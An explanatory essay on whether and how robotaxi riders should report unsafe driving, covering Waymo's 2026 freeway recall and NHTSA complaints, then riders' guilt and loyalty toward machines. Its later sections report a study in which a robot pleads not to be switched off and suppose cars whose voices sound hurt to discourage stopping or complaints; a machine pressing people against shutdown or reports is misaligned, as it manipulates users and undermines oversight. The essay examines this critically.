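The order does not require riders to report, since it applies only to the companies NHTSA has served with it. State traffic codes generally require the driver to report a crash, and some pass the duty to another occupant if the driver is physically unable to. Legislators wrote those rules for human drivers, and it is uncertain how they would apply to a car without one. A supervising driver is still the driver, so the ordinary rules apply.

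### Where a rider can report

A rider can report unsafe driving to the vehicle's operator. On its *Feedback* help page, Waymo invites comments on driving behavior, among other things, and says its team regularly reviews them. The form automatically attaches a timestamp and a screenshot, and riders can add pictures. Waymo directs complaints to its support team instead, so a rider should probably use Support after a dangerous trip.

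Outsiders can't easily tell what the company does with these messages. In a blog post about how rider feedback shapes its service, Waymo's examples of changes it had made were a message explaining when a route might differ from what the rider expected and clearer information about where the car might pull over. Neither changed how the car drives. The post dates from 2020, though, and Waymo may have fixed driving faults after complaints without announcing it.

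Anyone can complain to NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator, online, by phone or by mail. According to the agency's chart of the process, its staff review every complaint and post it on the agency's website. They may contact the person for more detail, and may analyze how severe the hazard is, how likely it is to occur and how many vehicles it affects. The agency can then open a formal investigation. It can order a recall if the company won't start one, but it cannot send help to a rider whose car is driving unsafely.

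NHTSA administered nearly 900 recalls in 2020 and says that "many" of them began with a complaint from the public. Edmunds goes further and claims that complaints to NHTSA or to manufacturers prompt almost all recalls. Most of the 2020 recalls involved ordinary cars, whose makers depend on owners to report faults much more than a robotaxi company does.

**State regulators.** States can restrict where a fleet operates, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November. Walker Smith and Wansley explain that California has written rules for robotaxis, while Arizona has applied its existing ride-hailing rules, so where a rider should report depends on the state. The San Francisco Fire Department also logged about 50 written reports of driverless cars interfering with its work from January to August 2023, according to City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless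 AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The reports included near misses with firefighters and their equipment, some of which would not meet the federal definition of a crash.

Engadget advises riders to treat a robotaxi crash like any other, and to call 911 if anyone is seriously hurt. The car should contact the company's support staff automatically, but if nobody gets in touch, the rider should contact them through the app. Police can also make an independent record of the scene, which could help a rider or pedestrian who later disputes the company's account.

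### How the construction-zone incidents led to a recall

Waymo's 2026 freeway recall is the clearest recent case for judging what reports achieve. Most of the dates below come from the amended filing that Waymo submitted in July and NHTSA published.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, once on the first date and five times on the second. |
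| April 20 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the incidents. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars handled closures. |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area. |
| May 19 | The committee met and restricted freeway driving again. Slade posted his video. |
| May 21 | Waymo announced that it had paused freeway service. |
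| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall. |
| June 16 | Waymo began updating the software. |
| June 17 | NHTSA acknowledged the recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles. |
| June 25 | Freeway rides began to resume. |
| June 29 | All of Waymo's cars capable of driverless operation had the new software. |

*Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (Roy and Gomes, 2026) reported that the freeway suspension covered San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Waymo kept its cars running on city streets.

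The update made the cars better at recognizing freeway construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered such a zone. Waymo did not mention riders' unanswered calls in the recall documents, so if Slade complained about his, the documents don't show that anyone fixed the problem.

Waymo does not explain in either version of its filing how it learned of the 13 incidents, and it mentions no complaint, call or video, so it is unclear whether any rider's report played a part. Slade's video could have influenced the committee, which met on the day he posted it. But that was also the day after the incidents, and the committee had met just as quickly in April, when there was no widely shared video to prompt it. Waymo's own monitoring probably detected at least some of the cars. The company said in a statement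 quoted by The Washington Times that it had "proactively notified state and federal regulators." If that is accurate, NHTSA did not need a rider to tell it either.

Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, is more suspicious. He compares the case with two earlier Waymo recalls. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but could set off again while its lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Koopman says that each time, Waymo tried a quick fix, had further incidents, and announced a recall only after prominent news stories. He acknowledges that this correlation doesn't prove the stories caused the recalls.

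Waymo restricted freeway driving in April without public pressure, so it does not need a viral video to act. But the dates fit a narrower version of his claim, that publicity may have made Waymo more willing to call the problem a safety defect and conduct a formal recall. A formal recall puts the fault on the public record and gives the regulator a way to follow up. In its acknowledgment letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA reminded Waymo that it must submit eight quarterly status reports, followed by three annual ones.

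### When other riders could report the same fault

If the rider in each of those seven cars had only a 10 percent chance of reporting, the chance that nobody reported would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. A rider might reasonably have thought that somebody else would complain, but riders in different cars have no easy way of knowing what the others have done.

Extra reports are useful, unlike extra presses of a stop button. NHTSA explains on an archived page that similar complaints from several people about the same product can suggest a defect that warrants an investigation. On another older page, it says that it does not require a specific number of complaints before it looks into a problem. One report might therefore be enough for NHTSA to act, but a second or third helps show that the first rider's experience was not a one-off.

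The duty to report weakens as reports accumulate. Once NHTSA has opened an investigation and the company has taken its cars off the freeway, another account of the same fault adds very little. A report becomes important again if the rider sees the fault after the company says it has been fixed. Waymo's cars repeated construction-zone errors in May, after the company had taken steps to prevent them, and more cars entered a closed stretch of freeway in November, after the recall. A rider on one of those trips had evidence that the remedy wasn't good enough.

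### Who should be finding the faults

Asking riders to report can look like getting customers to do a company's safety testing for free. Riders are also unreliable testers, because some are asleep and some cars are empty, like the one that stopped in flood water in Atlanta in May. A company that waited for complaints would miss those incidents, and could later defend itself by saying that no one had complained.

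Federal investigators have taken a similar position on Level 2 cars. After the BlueCruise crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that NHTSA require new cars with such systems to automatically alert the manufacturer to reportable crashes. The public seems to agree that companies should do the reporting. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,228 American adults, 89 percent said that companies should have to tell regulators about collisions and other incidents in which their self-driving vehicles jeopardize safety.

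A rider who has seen something dangerous should still report it. A neighbor who smells gas should call the gas company even though the company ought to inspect its own pipes, and calling doesn't make the leak his fault or reduce what the company owes if the house explodes. The objection is right that riders should not have to look for faults. But a rider who notices a near miss and stays silent deserves mild criticism, though not blame for the next crash.

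A rider's complaint also gives the public a description of a crash that the company does not control. Consumer Reports points out that companies can ask NHTSA to keep their own written descriptions confidential.

### The company, the regulator or a video

| | Speed | Accuracy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Can restrict its cars within a day | Can check the account against its recordings | Judges its own product |
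| NHTSA | Usually much slower | Can demand the company's data | Does not answer to the company |
| Public video | Hours if it spreads, but many never do | Shows part of the event, without the car's logs | Outside the company's control |

A rider should normally tell the company first, because it can act fastest. But the company may treat the report as a customer-service matter. The Washington Times reports that Waymo offered Slade three free rides worth up to $40 each, which might be a decent apology but doesn't address the software. If the car could have seriously hurt somebody, the rider should also complain to NHTSA.

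Nobody has a duty to post a video. Posting one can draw attention to a problem that a company would rather handle quietly, but it also spreads any mistakes. SFist's doubtful claim that a remote operator took over Slade's car came from one of his videos. A rider who does post should also send the uncut video to the company and NHTSA, with the time and place, and separate what he saw from what he guessed. A specific description such as "We drove through cones and I heard a siren" is more useful to an engineer than "the Waymo freaked out."

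## Guilt and loyalty toward a machine one reports

A rider who knows what he saw and where to report it may still feel bad about reporting it. The car may have taken him home safely fifty times before it drove through traffic cones, and complaining can feel a little like informing on somebody. He may feel guilty about harm the car did while he was in it, or about switching it off or reporting it, or he may feel loyal enough to it to keep quiet. No published study seems to have asked people who reported an automated vehicle whether they felt any of this. The closest evidence comes from studies of imagined crashes, laboratory games and experiments with small robots, so it is only a rough guide.

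### Guilt about harm the car did

Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who sees the accident will wish it had not happened, but the driver will also feel something that a passer-by cannot, because he is the one who hit the child. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* distinguishes it from guilt, which applies to faulty or wrongful behavior.

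Williams thought that other people would be right to tell the driver it was not his fault, but that we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily.

Zhao's *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* describes the real case of Darin Strauss, who at eighteen hit and killed a classmate with his car after she swerved her bicycle across two lanes into his path. He had been driving at a safe speed and probably could not have stopped in time, and the police found him not at fault. Strauss did not blame himself either, but he felt guilty for decades because, as he put it, "I had killed someone."

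Zhao calls this feeling guilt, while Williams would probably have called it agent-regret. People ordinarily use "guilt" for both, so someone who says he feels guilty after a crash may not be admitting fault.

Reassurance often fails to help people like Strauss. Helmreich (2025) writes in *Guilt Without Fault* that such people know they deserve no criticism, but their guilt seems fitting to them, and they feel they should not even try to overcome it. Some theorists have concluded that such guilt can be justified. Helmreich disagrees, and he seems right if guilt means believing one did wrong. But Strauss could give up that belief, or never have held it, and still regret what happened in a way a stranger would not.

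These feelings can become an illness. *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* compares agent-regret with moral injury, which affects 12 to 18 percent of returning American troops and can involve shame, self-condemnation and feelings of worthlessness. Soldiers can develop it after failing to prevent a death as well as after causing one. These figures don't measure how common moral injury is among riders, but someone who watched his robotaxi hit a cyclist could easily be tormented by the thought that he should have pressed the button sooner.

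Agent-regret fits some occupants better than others. A supervising driver is close to Williams's lorry driver, since he was at the controls and chose to turn the automation on. A robotaxi rider only ordered the car and told it where to go. If it kills someone, he is much like a passenger whose taxi driver has killed someone, and may be more a witness than an agent. But a rider whose stop request led to a collision helped cause it, and he might feel agent-regret even if stopping was the right decision.

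An essay published by the Prindle Institute, an ethics center, warns that as cars become more reliable, drivers will be tempted to think themselves "as blameless as a mere spectator" when their cars hurt someone. That thought may be true, but it can hide the special connection between a driver's agency and the accident. The warning suits an owner who sends his car on errands every day. A robotaxi rider is nearly a spectator, and he is probably more likely to blame himself too much than too little.

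*Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* suggests looking to tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, and to restorative justice for better ways to respond to harm one caused by accident. In restorative justice, the person who did the harm often meets the person who suffered it. A rider might want to find out whether the cyclist survived, or tell the family what he saw. Giving investigators a full account is another way to do something for the people who were hurt, so agent-regret is, if anything, a reason to report.

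### Whether people think occupants should feel guilty

*Guilt Without Fault* (Aguiar, Hannikainen and Aguilar Barriga, 2022) reports three studies of what the public expects occupants to feel after accidents involving conventional and automated cars. In the first, people's judgments of responsibility were more closely associated with expressions of guilt than with sadness, remorse or anger.

In the other two studies, participants generally accepted the control condition. They denied that the occupants of an automated car should feel guilty about an accident, but still attributed guilt to them. The same three researchers had given a conference talk titled *I'd feel guilty but I shouldn't* (2019).

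People can expect a feeling and also think it unwarranted without contradicting themselves. Most people would expect a nervous flyer to be frightened during turbulence and would also tell him he had no reason to be. Participants' judgments about the law are more troubling. In the third study, they considered passengers in an automated car more legally liable than passengers in a conventional car, and even more liable than the conventional car's driver. The effect was especially strong when the researchers had prompted participants to think about the passengers' guilt.

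This ranking is hard to defend, because a conventional driver controls the car and a passenger in an automated car does not. It also goes further than Zhai and colleagues' finding that people hold robotaxi riders more responsible than taxi passengers. Participants may have expected the passenger to feel guilty and then treated that guilt as a sign that he had done something wrong.

If jurors reason in the same way, a rider who tells the court he feels terrible might seem more liable than one who shows no remorse. A judge could reasonably remind the jury that distress is not evidence of fault. A rider who files a report can also protect himself by describing what happened without apologizing. "I saw the cyclist about two seconds before we hit him" is useful to an investigator, whereas "I should have done something" is not, and it may not be true. However, Aguiar and colleagues' participants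 were judging imaginary occupants, and a jury would hear far more about what the rider could have done.

People may be especially quick to look for fault in road crashes. In *Crash of emotions*, Kotaskova, Azzamova, Paul and colleagues (2026) found that people repeatedly mix responsibility for car crashes with guilt and blame. Drawing on earlier social theory, they describe a road system in which people assume that harm is preventable and therefore attribute crashes to someone's failure, seldom to chance. When the software has failed and nobody knows which engineer wrote it, the occupant is the easiest person to suspect of being at fault, and he may suspect himself.

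### Whether handing a task to a machine relieves guilt

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, seem to have found that people can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. If so, a rider might feel less guilty than a driver because the software did the driving.

In their experiment, 149 people at a German university each solved ten logic puzzles. Each then decided whether a stranger's bonus would depend on his own answers or on those of an alternative. The alternative was another participant for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73, programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The computer picked one answer at random, and the stranger got the bonus only if it was right. Before learning what had happened, each participant stated how much he would, in each possible case, add to or take from the pay of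 the person responsible for his own bonus, up to €4 either way.

The table shows the average amounts for a wrong answer. They are all rewards because participants were generous on average, even when they lost the bonus.

| Alternative to one's own answers | Reward after one's own mistake | Reward after the delegate's mistake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | €0.73 | €0.83 | €0.10, not significant |
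| An algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 | €0.44, p = 0.041 |

When the answer was right, delegating made no significant difference to the reward in either group.

This is weak evidence about guilt, because Feier and colleagues measured how other people treated the delegator, not how he felt. The result for the algorithm is also only just significant. It comes from a comparison within the algorithm group, and finding a significant difference in that group but not in the other does not establish that people treat the two kinds of delegation differently. Participants did not seem to expect leniency either, since the shares who delegated to the algorithm (56 percent) and to a person (46 percent) did not differ significantly. Feier and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on guilt, by Strobel and Kirchkamp, in which people who shared a decision with a machine felt about as guilty and as responsible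 as people who shared it with another human.

The stakes may explain much of the contrast with Aguiar and colleagues. Nobody was hurt in the puzzle experiment, and the only loss was a small bonus. The delegator was also not inside the machine that made the mistake, as a car's occupant is. In the experiments by Zhai and colleagues, robotaxi riders attracted extra blame only when they were in the car, so people may care more about whether someone was present than whether they delegated the task. An owner whose empty car hits someone on the way to a parking space might therefore get the relief that Feier and colleagues describe, while an occupant might not.

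### Guilt about switching a machine off

People sometimes hesitate to switch off a machine that seems to mind. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a robot, making a weekly schedule and playing a question-and-answer game. The robot talked about itself as a person might with some participants and kept to the task with others. The experimenter secretly controlled it from another room. At the end, participants could choose whether to switch it off, and in about half of the sessions the robot objected.

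Of the 43 people who heard the robot object to being switched off, 13 left it on. Participants hesitated longest when the robot had been businesslike until it objected. Horstmann and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had already formed of the robot.

Thirty of the 43 still switched the robot off, even though leaving it on would have hurt nobody. Other experiments described by Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people will override their discomfort if someone tells them to. In a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the student, every participant gave it the highest electric shock, although many felt sorry for it. In another study, everyone obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed, perhaps from nerves.

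Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University in the Netherlands and her colleagues have studied how people respond when a robot seems to suffer. They showed some participants videos of people treating robots well or badly, and sometimes asked participants to shake a robot violently themselves. The robot sometimes did nothing and sometimes played a pitiful crying sound, according to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*. Wieringa says in Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot* that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that can pretend to be distressed. With the right manipulation, people can even become slightly more inclined to believe a robot is in pain.

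Pressing "Pull over" in a robotaxi is unlike harming a machine that begs for mercy, because the car shows no distress and the request does not switch it off. Filing a complaint the next day is even less like it. In an emergency, fear for oneself and other people would probably outweigh any sympathy for the car. Guilt seems more likely to affect a report, because the rider is safe by then and has time to feel sorry for the car.

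### Loyalty to a machine on one's own side

Psychologists have studied loyalty to machines mostly by putting people and robots on the same team. *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* (de Jong, Hortensius and colleagues, 2021) describes four experiments with 361 participants, in which people felt more empathy for teammates than for opponents, whether these were humans or robots.

People can abandon this loyalty when it becomes inconvenient. In *Can Moral Rightness (Utilitarian Approach) Outweigh the Ingroup Favoritism Bias*, Chavez Gonzalez, Fraune and Wullenkord (2022) had teams of two humans and two robots compete in an online game. Participants then chose who would do an extra, unpleasant task. They generally favored their own team, but they gave the task to their own team's robots more often than to members of the other team. Chavez Gonzalez and colleagues had not expected this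 and could only speculate about the reason.

Neither experiment asked anyone to report a teammate. When researchers have offered that choice in mixed teams of humans and robots, participants reported human and robot wrongdoers about equally often, whether or not the wrongdoer was on their own team. They judged wrongdoers on their own team more harshly, including robots. A few participants reported a robot that had done nothing wrong. This happened more often to robots than to humans, but the numbers were too small to be conclusive. So people may be about as likely to accuse a machine unfairly as to protect it.

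A robotaxi rider also probably does not think of the car as a teammate. A supervising driver might. Charlie, who calls his Tesla's automated driving "Ego" and corrects its mistakes every day, has something much more like a partnership with it. But drivers have a more ordinary reason to keep quiet, since a report may lead someone to ask what they were doing at the time. A man who was reading his messages when his car ran a red light may tell himself that he does not want to make trouble for a good car when he is really protecting himself.

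### Whether loyalty to a machine is a reason to stay silent

Feeling loyal to something does not show that one owes it loyalty. The argument that riders owe their cars none goes roughly as follows:

1. We owe loyalty only to someone whom we would wrong by being disloyal, or who could be loyal to us in return.
2. Today's cars cannot be wronged and cannot be loyal to anyone.
3. So a rider owes his car no loyalty.

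It is hard to find a case of loyalty owed to an object apart from anyone who made, owned or loved it. A man who keeps his father's old truck running, for example, is being loyal to his father. The first step may still seem too strict, because people are loyal to football clubs, countries and dead friends, and a dead friend cannot return that loyalty. But a club or a country consists largely of people, and someone who breaks a promise to a dead friend may well wrong the person who once relied on that promise.

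The second step is an assumption about current machines that public reactions cannot settle. Sari Nijssen, a researcher quoted in *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), says that people give robots moral value under certain conditions. That describes people's beliefs about robots, which can be mistaken. Fifty safe rides don't create a debt either, because the rider paid for each one.

#### Habits and character

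Someone can accept all this and still worry about what callousness toward machines does to people. Robert Sparrow, who would ban human driving once machines are safer, has written that "viciousness towards robots is real viciousness." A man who beats a robot dog for fun may be showing or strengthening a cruel streak, even if the dog feels nothing. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed participants 16 videos of abuse and found no significant difference between how participants judged the morality of abusing a robot and that of doing the same to a human.

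Sparrow does not think kindness to a robot is a virtue in the same way, because he thinks a virtuous act needs a recipient that can feel. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh replies that virtue and vice should be symmetrical. He argues that being vicious also takes practical understanding, since someone who sets out to harm a robot has to know where it is vulnerable.

Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether the public shares Sparrow's intuition. They asked 146 adults in the United States to rate short stories about people treating robots well or badly. Participants' opinions of each person's virtue rose and fell about symmetrically with how permissible they thought the action was, so the study did not confirm the asymmetry. The test was weak, however, because answers to the three questions about permissibility were barely consistent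 with one another. Their reliability score was 0.288, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Even a perfect survey would measure only whom people admire, not whether that admiration is justified.

A rider does not need to settle this dispute before filing a report. If Sparrow is right, staying silent for the car's sake is not a virtue, because the car cannot feel. On Coeckelbergh's view, treating a machine kindly can be a virtue, but it requires good judgment, and protecting the reputation of a car that may run someone over shows poor judgment. Wang and colleagues, in defining temperance toward robots, also warn against excessive attachment and over-reliance.

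A rider who reports a dangerous vehicle is telling the truth about it so that the same thing does not happen to somebody else, which is a good habit. This is very different from kicking a robot dog, because the rider isn't enjoying the machine's apparent suffering or taking out his temper on it. The argument from character gives him a reason not to vandalize the vehicle, but not a reason against reporting it.

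#### The company and its staff

Some of what feels like loyalty to the car is probably concern for people. A rider may like the company, want driverless cars to succeed, or have spoken to a friendly support worker during the trip. Unlike the car, these people can be wronged, so the rider's concern for them deserves a serious answer.

A blind rider who can finally travel alone has a lot to lose if complaints take the service off the road. He might think that reporting one scraped cone is not worth that risk. But an unreported fault that later kills someone is likely to do the service more damage than a complaint that leads to a repair. He can also limit the harm to the company by reporting the incident to it and to the regulator without posting a video.

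The possible harm to a support worker is a stronger reason for care. A complaint could turn an employee who had too many cars to watch into a moral crumple zone. The rider can make this less likely by writing down how long he waited and what the car was doing, and by asking how many cars each worker handles. He does not have to guess that the worker was lazy. He should report even a worker he liked who ignored an obvious danger, although he might reasonably feel sorry about it. A test operator may owe his colleagues some loyalty, but that does not justify hiding unsafe driving, because reporting it is part of his job.

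### Why a report need not hurt the machine

Someone who still thinks his car has interests that matter morally has to ask what a report would do to it. People hesitate to report a friend for drunk driving because he may lose his license or go to jail. After Waymo's construction-zone recall, by contrast, its cars got new software and went back to carrying riders on the freeway. If the car were a friend, reporting it would be more like telling a doctor about his blackouts than turning him in to the police.

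Failing to report a fault may also be worse for the car than reporting it. A vehicle that keeps entering closed lanes may be wrecked, and a fleet that hurts people may lose its permission to operate. Anyone who wants a particular robotaxi to stay on the road has good reason to report its faults early so they can be fixed.

Reporting a fault can lead to the loss of a car its owner is attached to. The company might retire an old model after enough complaints, or an update might change the software so much that the owner feels the car he liked is gone. It wouldn't be foolish for him to miss it. But if the old software could kill a road worker, his attachment doesn't excuse hiding the fault, just as fondness for an old gas heater doesn't excuse leaving it on in a rented room when it leaks carbon monoxide.

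### Cars with names and voices

Makers can influence these feelings. In an experiment published in 2014, Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put people in a driving simulator with an ordinary car, an automated car, or the same automated car with a female voice and the name Iris. Participants trusted Iris more than the nameless automated car to drive competently, although both drove the same way. They also blamed Iris less for a crash that another driver caused.

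Blaming the car less was fair in that case, since the crash was not its fault. The experiment did not test whether people would be slow to report Iris for its own mistake. The extra trust is a clearer problem, at least for a supervising driver, who is supposed to watch for mistakes. A pleasant voice is no evidence that the car will make fewer of them. If the voice makes him relax, the maker has made his job harder and should not put all the blame on him when he does it badly.

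Wieringa warns that companies may find ways to profit from robots that manipulate people's emotions. A carmaker could give its cars a voice that sounds hurt when a rider ends a trip early, or that asks for another chance before the rider sees the complaint form. Telling riders that the voice is only software might not protect them much if a convincing show of distress can still sway them.

Removing the car's personality might not help much. In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, people hesitated longest before switching off a businesslike robot that pleaded to stay on, so a plain voice that suddenly pleads may sway a rider even more than a charming one. Makers should ensure that the car never responds to a stop request with an emotional appeal. It can still give a factual warning, such as "There is traffic behind us", which a rider needs before stopping on a freeway.

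A friendly voice can also help by calming a frightened rider, explaining why the car braked and telling him how to send a report. But if it says only "Sorry about that!" after the car has clipped a row of cones, he may feel that the matter is closed, since people normally accept an apology and move on. A short message that the car may have made a mistake, with a button for reporting it, would serve him and the next rider better.

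Riders also need to know whether the voice they hear belongs to a person. Slade could describe the one he heard only as "a remote operator or something". If it was a recording, he owed it nothing, but a complaint could get a live employee into trouble, and a considerate rider would want to be fair to the employee.
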